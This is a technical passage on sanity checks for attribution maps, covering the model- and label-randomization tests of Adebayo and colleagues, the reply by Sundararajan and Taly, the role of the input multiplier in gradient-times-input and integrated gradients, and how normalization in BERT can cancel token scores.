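The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch, using their means, variances and covariance. The fourth, the correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates these records between the maps. "Gradient" here means a change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the derivative of the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues used these two measures only for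 the ImageNet maps, with the signs kept, because both are designed for natural images.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what unrelated maps would score. For the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the averages on all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. Two noise images compared with each other scored at most 0.078. A clearly higher score therefore means that two maps have something in common, but what they share could be the photograph, which noise doesn't contain. They examined that possibility separately by multiplying photographs by random vectors.

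### Which maps changed

The gradient map and the GradCAM map both changed when the model's weights changed. GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces a set of small images, each showing where one filter responded. GradCAM averages the gradient of the class score over each image, multiplies the image by that average, adds up the results, and sets negative values in the sum to 0. This gives a coarse map of the regions that support the class.

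Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network they had randomized. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but replaces negative values with 0 whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU. The researchers show the practical danger with an X-ray of a child's hand, from a contest to predict a patient's age from the bones. The map for a trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the one for a completely random network. A doctor shown the random network's map could easily believe that the network had examined the bones.

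Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Its output also didn't change when the model was randomized, even though the GradCAM map does respond to the weights. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) find it natural that the method inherits the problems of guided backpropagation. Gradient-times-input also has one factor that depends on the weights and one that doesn't, so one might expect it to behave the same way.

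Randomizing the model changed the gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps only partly. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the bird's shape is still recognizable in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 have been randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute maps, SSIM and HOG all reflect this resemblance to the original maps, but the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When single layers were randomized, both methods' maps again kept the structure of the input, and the guided maps hardly changed whichever layer was random.

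On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients coincide. By this measure, the products are as sensitive to the weights as the gradient is. This is plausible for gradient-times-input because the original and randomized networks receive the same input, so at any pixel that isn't 0, their products have the same sign exactly when their gradients do. Kokhlikyan and colleagues later repeated the cascade on an Inception network and also found a signed correlation close to zero after the first step, with and without the multiplier in integrated gradients.

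The measures don't always match the paper's verdicts. On Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM stayed among the highest, along with those of the two guided methods, although the paper lists GradCAM as passing. GradCAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may explain the high SSIM. The paper sets no passing threshold for any of the four measures, so its verdicts also depend on how the maps look.

Researchers still use the test with much the same measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses signed rank correlation, SSIM and HOG as a complementary check on its own attribution methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) ran the cascade on VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLUs, and found that ε-LRP maps still had a HOG correlation of 0.457 with the originals after full randomization. Since ε-LRP matches gradient-times-input when ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, this supports the finding that gradient-times-input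 maps keep some of their structure.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The label randomization test uses networks that have been trained successfully on shuffled labels. This addresses a possible objection to testing networks with random weights, which is that nobody would want to explain a useless network. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label "7" and the next 0 the label "3". They then trained the CNN and the MLP until each classified more than 95% of its training images according to the shuffled labels.

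A network can fit randomized labels only by memorizing, since the labels are unrelated to the shapes in the images. On new images it does no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. The GradCAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. For a handwritten 0, the map of the network trained on shuffled labels showed positive scores along most of the digit.

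The maps for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients changed too, particularly in their signs, but the digit was still clearly visible. Its shape was especially well preserved on MNIST because the background pixels are 0 and always score 0 under these two methods. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst who only looked at these maps could conceivably mistake them for legitimate explanations. Their warning is fair for absolute-value maps. A signed map gives the analyst more information, but she would need to know which signs to expect, which is much harder for a photograph than for a digit.

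### What the paper counts as a failure

Adebayo and colleagues report that the gradient and GradCAM pass their randomization tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. For the remaining methods, including gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, they report a "visual perception versus ranking dichotomy", meaning that the maps look alike before and after randomization but the signed scores rank the pixels differently.

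Later summaries often omit this distinction. Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that integrated gradients with the multiplier "fails sanity checks" on images, and say the same of gradient-times-input. They also credit Adebayo and colleagues with the claim that gradient-based methods are inadequate for explaining models, although the plain gradient passed. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues list the two products alongside the failing methods as "not so convincing" and call any method that multiplies by the input strange. They also note that the results conflict with the theoretical case for completeness, and they do conflict if a good map must not show the input.

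The review by Wang and colleagues is closer to the original because it names only the two guided methods as examples of independence from the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists guided backpropagation and deconvolution as the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues don't describe testing deconvolution, an older method on which guided backpropagation builds, but they cite a theoretical paper by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that both methods partly reconstruct the input.

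The confusion comes partly from the original paper. It suggests in its discussion that methods resembling gradient-times-input "could conceivably mostly return the input", which reads like a failure even though the paper doesn't call it one in its list of contributions.

An earlier version, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that random networks produce explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. It used 200 test images from each dataset, measured only rank correlation, and did not yet include gradient-times-input.

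Even those results were less uniform than the claim. The guided methods showed no change, while the correlations for the gradient and integrated gradients dropped at first and then held fairly steady as the middle blocks were randomized. The gradient changed the most as the randomization approached the lowest layers, which the workshop paper calls surprising. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, objected among other things that the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. The later paper reports rank correlation with and without signs and counts the gradient as passing, so it matters which version a claim comes from. Others have objected to the design of the published tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of tasks confounds the results.

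### Edges without a trained model

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector is not trained on data and does not use the classifier. For photographs of the junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, its output still looks very similar to some of the attribution maps. It also traces the outline of the bird, which most people would expect a bird classifier to use. A viewer who already believes that the network recognizes birds by their shape will therefore take even the edge detector's output as confirmation.

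Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues also blanked out everything in a photograph except the edges and computed the maps again. They conclude that saliency methods mostly use the edges of an image, but in the figure caption they note a resemblance between the old and new maps only for guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, so this comparison doesn't support that conclusion for gradient-times-input.

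Two explanations have been proposed for why a random network produces edges at all. One is the design of the network. The workshop paper cites an experiment in which a CNN with random weights turned MNIST digits into features, and a simple classifier trained on those features had an error of only 2%. A random CNN evidently preserves much of an image's structure. The workshop paper therefore conjectures that the lowest layers, which respond to simple features such as edges even without training, dominate the maps.

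The other explanation comes from two very simple models. In one, a linear model with random weights, the gradient map is white noise because it consists of the weights themselves. Integrated gradients multiplies that noise by the image, so it gives a noisy version of the input.

The paper's formula for the scores in the second case, (x − baseline)·w/2, mistakenly includes a factor of one half, which comes from an extra variable inside the integral. The gradient of a linear model is w everywhere, so the score should be (x − baseline)·w, as completeness also requires. With the extra half, the two investments would score 52,500 and 5,000 dollars, which add up to only half of the 115,000. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about appearance, since halving every score leaves the pattern of the map unchanged.

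The second model has a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 random weights over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up all the outputs. Each pixel contributes to nine ReLUs, one for each position of the filter that covers it. A ReLU that is on passes the corresponding weight back to the pixel, and a ReLU that is off passes back 0. The gradient at a pixel is therefore the sum of those of the nine weights whose ReLUs are on:

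gradient = a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + a₉·w₉

where each a is 1 or 0. The brightness of the image affects the gradient only by switching ReLUs on or off. In an evenly lit region they are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the filter weights the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2. In the middle of the row, the brightness drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and it is constant on each side of the drop.

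| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU centred here | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with all weights reversed in sign | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

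The gradient is 1 in both the bright and the dark region and differs from 1 only around the edge. Gradient-times-input shows both the edge and the difference in brightness between the two regions. Reversing the sign of every weight produces a very different model, yet the edge appears at the same four pixels. The edge doesn't show with filter weights of 2, 1 and −2, because all the ReLUs stay on and the gradient is 1 throughout. But in a layer with many random filters, at least one would probably show it.

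This analysis complicates the case against the multiplier. The edges in the table are already in the gradient before it is multiplied by the input, because the input determines which ReLUs are on. Mucsányi and colleagues notice something similar in the junco maps. As the network becomes random, the SmoothGrad map turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise, even though SmoothGrad has no input multiplier here. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that a similar principle may hold for networks with many convolutional layers.

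## How much similarity the input produces by itself

A random network's gradients already follow some of the edges in an image, so comparing trained networks with random ones can't isolate the effect of multiplying by the input. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without any network. They multiplied one photograph, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated vectors of random numbers and compared the products. The vectors stand in for the gradients of two unrelated models, so anything the products share must come from the photograph.

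### One image and two random vectors

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the input by random vectors, drawn from either a truncated normal or a uniform distribution, and compared the products on all their similarity measures as they increased the noise. They report that the input dominates the product even when the random vectors change drastically. They therefore suggest that methods resembling gradient-times-input may mostly return the input when the gradients look like noise, and they add that gradients tend to look like noise.

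The submitted version of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues showed the effect on MNIST. An anonymous reviewer objected that it mainly holds for images with large black areas, and expected strong noise to change the rank correlation considerably on photographs. The reviewer thought the real fault of these methods was that they give the value 0 a special role. That makes some sense for digits, where 0 means no stroke, but in a photograph black is no more special than grey or white. The published version uses ImageNet photographs.

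The example below illustrates the input's effect using two made-up vectors, chosen to have a rank correlation of exactly 0 whether or not their signs are kept.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| First vector | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Second vector | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
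| First product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The absolute values of the two products have a rank correlation of 0.97. In both, the four black pixels tie for last, and the two bright pixels rank above the two dim ones. With the signs kept, the rank correlation is only 0.03.

Making the random numbers larger would not change either figure. Multiplying every number in a vector by ten also multiplies every score by ten, so the order of the scores stays the same.

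### The reply by Sundararajan and Taly

Sundararajan and Taly were replying to the workshop version of the paper, which compared only absolute maps. They defend only integrated gradients, which they introduced with a third researcher. They claim only that the experiment doesn't show attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy. They discuss only MNIST but expect the same problems to affect other methods and tasks.

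They repeated the cascade on MNIST, with a black image as the baseline. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals in three ways and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen digits.

| Rank correlation | Result as the network becomes random |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | remains high, as in the workshop paper |
| Absolute scores, only pixels that aren't black | drops sharply once the output layer is random, then stays around 0.4 |
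| Signed scores, all pixels | falls to 0 |

All three rows describe the same maps, which appear almost unchanged or completely unrelated depending only on the measure. Sundararajan and Taly say the high figure comes from ignoring the signs and counting pixels that must score zero because of the baseline. The plateau at 0.4 has a separate cause, the brightness of the remaining pixels.

### Shared zeros

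Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, their attributions are exactly 0 in every network, trained or not. Sundararajan and Taly show how such shared zeros raise rank correlation, using two random vectors of 784 positive numbers, one for each pixel in an MNIST image. They set more and more entries to 0 at the same positions in both vectors. The rank correlation between the vectors is already above 0.8 when half the entries are 0, and it approaches 1 as the number of zeros increases.

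They give this result as a plot, but a short calculation gives a formula. Let p be the fraction of pixels that are 0 in both maps, and suppose the remaining scores are positive and unrelated. Dividing each rank by the number of pixels makes the ranks run from 0 to 1 and average 1/2. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks, so each gets their average, p/2. The other ranks are spread evenly from p to 1 and average (1 + p)/2.

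Spearman's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by their variance. The nonzero pixels are in unrelated orders in the two maps, so only the gap between the zeros and the rest contributes to the covariance. The zeros lie (1 − p)/2 below the overall average, and the rest lie p/2 above it on average:

covariance = p·((1 − p)/2)² + (1 − p)·(p/2)² = p(1 − p)/4

The variance also includes the spread of the nonzero ranks around their own average, which adds (1 − p)³/12. Dividing and simplifying gives

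rank correlation = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

| Fraction of shared zeros | Rank correlation of otherwise unrelated absolute maps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

The value of 0.86 at 50% agrees with Sundararajan and Taly's plot, and the value of 0.98 at 80% accounts for the correlation of nearly 1 that they set out to explain.

At 80% shared zeros, the measure can hardly respond to the model at all. If the nonzero pixels have a rank correlation of r among themselves, the formula becomes

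rank correlation = (3p + r·(1 − p)²) / (3p + (1 − p)²)

Even if randomizing the network exactly reversed the order of the stroke pixels (r = −1), the rank correlation over the whole image would still be 0.97. Any reordering of the stroke pixels gives a correlation between 0.97 and 1, so a value of 0.98 on MNIST is not evidence that the scores ignore the weights.

The same effect is extreme in the DNA sequences. Three of the four numbers at each position are 0, so the absolute maps of two networks with unrelated gradients would have a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation would be 0 if only the letters present were compared, because their inputs are all 1 and so scale every gradient equally.

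Sundararajan and Taly call the high correlation on MNIST an artifact of the baseline and propose counting only the pixels that differ from it. This is the right correction for testing whether the scores depend on the weights, because a pixel that scores 0 under every model provides no information about any of them. But the blank background makes the digit stand out in the map, so a measure that excludes it no longer captures why the two pictures look alike to viewers.

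The shared zeros also depend on the encoding. They would largely disappear if the digits were scaled from −1 to 1 with a baseline of 0, as in the tests by Ancona and colleagues.

Ordinary photographs usually have few pixels that are exactly 0, and shared zeros at 1% of the pixels raise the rank correlation to only 0.03. The zeros therefore can't be the main reason the absolute maps of the junco stayed similar.

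### Shared magnitudes

Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4 rather than 0. Sundararajan and Taly attribute the remaining correlation to the multiplier, which is the same for both networks and limits how far the correlation can fall. They checked this by multiplying the digits by random vectors, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with photographs. On the nonzero pixels, two such products had an average rank correlation of 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437. The correlation between the trained network and its randomized versions settled at about the same level.

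Kokhlikyan and colleagues also blame the multiplier, so the two sides agree on how the effect arises.

Sundararajan and Taly measured the 0.424 but did not derive it. Logarithms show where a figure of this size comes from, because they turn the product into a sum:

log |score| = log |pixel value| + log |gradient|

For two networks, the first term is the same and the second differs. Suppose that the gradients are unrelated to each other and to the brightness, and follow a normal distribution centred on 0. Let s² be the variance of the log pixel values, using natural logarithms. The covariance of the two log maps is then s², because that is all they share. The variance of each map is s² plus the variance of the log gradient magnitudes, which is π²/8, or about 1.23, for a normal distribution of any width. The correlation of the log magnitudes is therefore

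s² / (s² + π²/8)

The formula also gives the share of the variation in an absolute map's log scores that comes from the input, and the rest comes from the gradients. If all the pixels have the same brightness, s² is 0 and all the variation comes from the gradients.

Two simple images show how much this share can vary. In the first, half the pixels have a value of 0.1 and half have a value of 1. In the second, the two values are 0.5 and 1. The figures are calculated under the assumptions above, not measured on real networks.

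| Pixel values | s² | Correlation of log magnitudes | Rank correlation | Pairs in which the dim pixel scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 6% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 30% |

The rank correlation differs slightly from the correlation of the logarithms because it uses only the order of the scores. The last column explains the gap between the two images. A pixel a tenth as bright as another scores higher only if its gradient is more than ten times as large, which happens in only 6% of random pairs. If the pixel is half as bright, its gradient only has to be more than twice as large.

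In this model, the 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly measured would correspond to an s² of about 0.9, so a typical pixel would be brighter or darker than the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.6. That is plausible for MNIST, where the strokes are mostly white but have grey edges. Trained networks may depart from the model. For example, if a few gradients are far larger than the rest, the gradients would vary more than under a normal distribution, and the input's share would be smaller.

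The floor of 0.424 also changes what counts as a high correlation. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures with plain noise, which is a suitable reference for the gradient. Gradient-times-input should instead be compared with noise multiplied by the same image, because any two products share the image. On MNIST, unrelated gradients produce a rank correlation of about 0.4 between absolute maps, so a correlation of that size is not evidence of insensitivity to the model, although it would seem to be when compared with plain noise.

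The same comparison would be more informative on photographs. If the absolute maps of a trained and a random network were more alike than two maps made by multiplying the photograph by noise, the extra similarity would have to come from the gradients, for instance from edges that appear in both. Sundararajan and Taly did not run this comparison on photographs, so their explanation is well supported only for digits.

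### What the signs add

Both networks receive the same pixel value x, which can make both scores large but cannot make their signs agree. If the gradient at that pixel is g in the trained network and h in the random one, the scores are x·g and x·h, and their product is x²·g·h. When h is independent of g and averages 0, the expected value of this product is 0 for every pixel value. The covariance of the signed scores is therefore 0 on average.

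The rank correlation also averages zero if a random set of gradients is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs reverses the order of the scores in the second map, so a correlation of 0.3 becomes −0.3 and the two cancel on average. Shared zeros don't change this, because they are in the middle of a signed ranking rather than at the bottom.

This explains the fall to 0 that Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST and that Adebayo and colleagues later found on Inception v3. In both experiments, the part of the map that the weights control was most visible in the signs, which the workshop paper had discarded.

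However, randomizing the output layer is enough to make the signed correlation average 0 over many random draws, whatever the lower layers do. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant, so reversing the sign of those weights reverses the gradient at every pixel. Random weights centred on 0 are as likely as their reversal, so the positive and negative correlations cancel on average. This applies equally to the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues (2022) make the related criticism that maps made from random noise, which explain nothing, easily do well in this kind of randomization test.

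The average correlation could also be 0 if the two maps in every pair were identical except that half of the pairs had all their signs reversed. Those pairs would have a correlation of −1 and the rest 1. The result for nonzero pixels rules this out on MNIST, because the absolute correlation would then be 1, but Sundararajan and Taly found about 0.4, the level that noise multiplied by the digit produces. Together, the two results indicate that, for integrated gradients on these digits, the trained and randomized maps have little in common except the input.

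The total of the scores changes too. By completeness, it equals the class score for the digit minus the class score for a black image. Sundararajan and Taly print this total below each map, always for the original label, and it approaches 0 as more layers become random. This is correct, because a random network no longer gives the digit a high score for its class.

The size of the total is less reliable than the signs, though. The random weights in these experiments had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which tends to make every class score small. Larger random weights could give a large total of either sign, but multiplying all the output weights by ten wouldn't change the order of the signed scores.

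Keeping the signs doesn't remove every resemblance between two maps. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the signed gradient-times-input maps still showed some similarity under SSIM and HOG, probably because of how these measures work. The SSIM formula contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and in a patch where both maps are almost 0, these constants push the result towards 1. Dark regions of a photograph can therefore count as matches. HOG, in its common form, treats a change from dark to bright like one from bright to dark, so an outline can match even after its colours have been swapped. Both measures detect a resemblance that a viewer would notice but the signed rank correlation misses.

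### From scores to pictures

Most people view the signed scores for an image as a picture, and converting the scores into a picture can discard the information that depends on the model. Another anonymous reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues wrote that visual explanations are useless if people don't interpret them correctly, and asked what conclusions viewers were meant to draw.

Sundararajan and Taly argue that a faithful picture should show positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their pictures of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit switch from positive to negative as the network becomes random. The trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while the maps of the randomized networks look disjointed. This difference is visible by eye in a few digits when the maps are side by side, but a user normally has only one map and would have to recognize the disjointed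 pattern as a sign of trouble.

Rescaling the maps for display also discards the sum of their scores. Sundararajan and Taly stretch each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 255, which makes the tiny scores of a random network look as strong as those of a trained one. They acknowledge this and print the sums separately for that reason. Adebayo and colleagues scale their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They also acknowledge losing the sum, but contend that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. They may be right, in which case completeness, the main theoretical argument for integrated gradients, has no effect on what a viewer concludes from the picture.

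Sundararajan and colleagues displayed integrated gradients by scaling the pixels of the original photograph by their scores, which multiplies by the input a second time. For a grey image with a black baseline, each displayed value is then proportional to the averaged gradient times the square of the brightness. Squaring the brightness doubles its logarithm, which quadruples s². The correlation of the log magnitudes would rise from 0.52 to 0.81 in one of the two simple images and from 0.09 to 0.28 in the other. The scores would be unchanged, so such pictures overstate how closely the scores resemble the input.

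*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which shares authors with the reply, warns that ignoring the signs can make the maps of two very different networks look alike. It suggests green for positive scores and red for negative ones. It also reports that simple pictures hide most of the attribution, whatever the colours. When brightness is proportional to the score, only about the 500 highest-scoring pixels are visible. In a photograph of a fireboat, those pixels held 7.7% of the total magnitude. Showing 80% of it in an image of about a million pixels would take around 150,000 pixels. The figures were similar for gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

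Their remedy is to cap the highest scores, for example at the 99th percentile, so that weaker ones become visible. Smilkov and colleagues recommend the same cap for gradient maps, which can otherwise look almost entirely black because a few pixels have extreme gradients. However, the cap doesn't separate the influence of the weights from that of the image.

Signs are also harder to use on photographs than on digits. In the fireboat picture, negative scores always occurred next to positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge receive opposite signs. These pairs add clutter but little information, so the 2019 paper recommends showing experts both colours at first, then hiding the negative scores if they are mostly redundant. This is sensible for a single photograph, but once the negative scores are hidden, a viewer can't tell them from scores of zero,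 and the defence of integrated gradients rests partly on that distinction.

The reply concedes that attribution needs more work on careful visualization, and that it is unclear how viewers interpret the difference between the trained and the random maps. Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, write in their textbook that the junco's outline is always visible in the gradient-times-input maps and that the changes are "not so large", although the signed correlation for the same method had fallen to about 0.

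## Dropping or summing the multiplier in images and text

If the multiplier keeps the junco's outline visible in the map, the outline should fade without it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this by computing integrated gradients maps with and without the multiplier as they randomized the network layer by layer. They repeated the test on a language model, where the multiplier made little visible difference.

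### Photographs

For images, they ran the cascade on an Inception network in nine steps. From the third step on, the maps without the multiplier look like noise, while those with it still show the photograph. The SSIM between the original and the later maps was almost half as high without the multiplier as with it. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions from the first step, so it couldn't be used to detect this difference.

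The SSIM result supports the claim that the multiplier carries the photograph's structure into the map, but much of the similarity must have another source. Some may come from edges in the gradient itself, and some from SSIM counting two nearly blank patches as a match.

The main figure shows only one photograph, with 10 random draws of the weights at each step. The repeated draws show how much the result varies with the random weights, but not with the photograph. In an appendix, the SSIM averaged over ten photographs shows a similar pattern.

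The same experiments also measure infidelity, the squared error when the scores are used to predict how perturbing the input changes the output. Before any randomization, the average over ten photographs was 2.84 with the multiplier and 0.0001 without it. These figures can't be compared, because the perturbation was the whole difference between the input and the baseline in the first case and faint random noise in the second. The effect of a small change is much easier to predict from a slope than that of a large one.

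Infidelity is hard to interpret even for a single version. Randomizing the top layer reduced it from 2.84 to 0.064, although the network could no longer classify anything. Infidelity is a squared error, so it may have dropped because the random top layer produced smaller class scores.

### Sentences

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In the basic version of BERT, an older language model, an embedding has 768 numbers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT further on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Attribution gave each number in an embedding its own score, and 768 scores per token are hard to interpret, so the researchers added up each token's scores.

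Randomizing only the top layer changed the token scores, both with and without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of scores in the same proportions and 0 for two lists with no overall agreement. The median similarity, again over 10 random draws per layer, was close to zero for both versions. They conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images.

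That contrast depends partly on the choice of measure. Cosine similarity and signed rank correlation both keep the signs of the scores, and the median signed rank correlation was near zero on photographs as well as on sentences. SSIM detected the multiplier on photographs, but it is a measure for images. Comparing absolute token scores would have been a better counterpart for text, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

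The rank correlations on text also varied more from draw to draw, which short sentences are enough to explain. For n unrelated scores, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is 1/√(n − 1). The paper's example sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", has six words and a start marker, which gives seven scores and a standard deviation of 0.41. A single draw could easily give a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance.

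A language model learns its embeddings in training, whereas pixel values come from the photograph, so in text the multiplier also depends on the model's parameters. The cascade in these experiments stopped at the lowest attention layer and left the embeddings as trained, so the multiplier stayed the same throughout. Also randomizing the embeddings would have changed both the gradient and the multiplier.

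### From 768 products to one score

Kokhlikyan and colleagues offer two reasons why the input leaves less of a trace in text. Embeddings lack the strong patterns of an image, and positive and negative products cancel when they are added up. They didn't measure either effect separately, but the arithmetic of the sum shows what remains of the input. If e is the embedding and g is its gradient, the score of the token is

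e₁·g₁ + e₂·g₂ + … + e₇₆₈·g₇₆₈ = |e|·|g|·cos θ

where |e| and |g| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Suppose a random network's gradients are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on 0. The sum then also follows a normal distribution centred on 0, and its typical size is proportional to |e|. The individual numbers in the embedding no longer matter, only its length.

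The formula for shared magnitudes still applies, with the variance of the log embedding lengths replacing that of the log pixel values. If half the tokens had embeddings twice as long as the other half, the log magnitudes of two otherwise unrelated maps would have a correlation of 0.09. Without the summing, the correlation across the individual products would be much higher. It would be 0.5 if the embedding values were also normally distributed, because their log magnitudes would then have the same variance as those of the gradients.

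Cancellation alone doesn't remove the input's influence, however. Summing the scores in each square patch of a photograph would also cancel positive and negative scores, but a bright patch would still tend to get a larger total than a dark one. Text is different only if embeddings vary less in length than patches vary in brightness. That is plausible, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report embedding lengths, so the size of the remaining effect in BERT is unknown.

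### Sum or length

Another way to get one score per token is to take the norm (length) of the gradient vector. A small example, with the embedding (0.6, −0.8) and three different gradients, shows how this differs from the sum of products.

| Gradient | Sum of products | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.4 | 2.24 |
| (−2, −1) | −0.4 | 2.24 |
| (4, 3) | 0 | 5 |

Reversing the gradient flips the sign of the sum but leaves the gradient's length unchanged, so the length doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class. With a gradient of (4, 3), the output is very sensitive to the embedding, but the sum is 0 because making the embedding slightly longer or shorter wouldn't change the output.

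The sum of gradient times input is an input-scaled attribution, which estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The gradient's length is a marginal attribution, which gives the largest change in the output per unit change in the embedding. Taking the absolute value of the sum would remove its sign, as using the length does, but the result would still measure only changes along the embedding's own direction.

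Recent work on language models often uses the sum. *ABLE* (2026), which represents each model by its attribution scores to compare models, multiplies each question token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. It explains the log-probability of each answer option, so each token gets one score per option. It uses gradient-times-input partly because the method needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes the method in a comparison across six models.

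Adding up the gradient without multiplying by the embedding is a poor third option. It gives the change in output when all 768 numbers rise by the same amount, and no change of word corresponds to that. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, since rotating the axes of the embedding space changes it but not the sum of products or the length of the gradient. Kokhlikyan and colleagues apparently used this sum for the version without the multiplier. It has a more serious problem in BERT.

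### Why normalization can cancel the score

Transformers contain normalization layers, which bring the numbers for each token to a standard size. One common type, RMSNorm, divides them by their root mean square. Another, LayerNorm, subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all of a token's numbers would leave the result of either unchanged, except for the slight effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

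Suppose a model uses an embedding only through such a layer. In the simplest case,

f = w·e / |e|

where w is a list of weights and w·e is the sum of the products of weights and embedding values. The gradient for each eᵢ is

gᵢ = wᵢ / |e| − (w·e)·eᵢ / |e|³

Multiplying each gradient by eᵢ and summing over i gives (w·e)/|e| − (w·e)·|e|²/|e|³, which is 0. For w = (1, 2) and e = (3, 4), |e| = 5 and the output is 11/5 = 2.2. The gradients are −0.064 and 0.048, and the products are −0.192 and 0.192. The token's score is 0, even though the whole output comes from it.

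The earlier proof of completeness explains this result. It relied on the output growing in proportion to the input. More generally, if multiplying the input by λ multiplies the output by λⁿ, the products sum to n times the output. In a ReLU network without biases, n is 1. For a normalized embedding, n is 0, so the products sum to zero.

The length of the gradient doesn't vanish here, but it still depends on the input scale. In the example, doubling the embedding to (6, 8) leaves the output at 2.2 but halves the gradient's length from 0.08 to 0.04. A marginal attribution therefore favours tokens with short embeddings when embeddings pass through a normalization layer. Multiplying the embedding's length by the gradient's, |e|·|g|, would cancel this effect but still give no sign.

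LayerNorm adds another complication because it subtracts the mean. Adding the same amount to every number in an embedding doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the entries of the embedding's gradient sum to 0. BERT applies LayerNorm to its embeddings before the first attention layer. If Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the gradient at the word embeddings and summed its entries without the multiplier, every token should have scored exactly 0.

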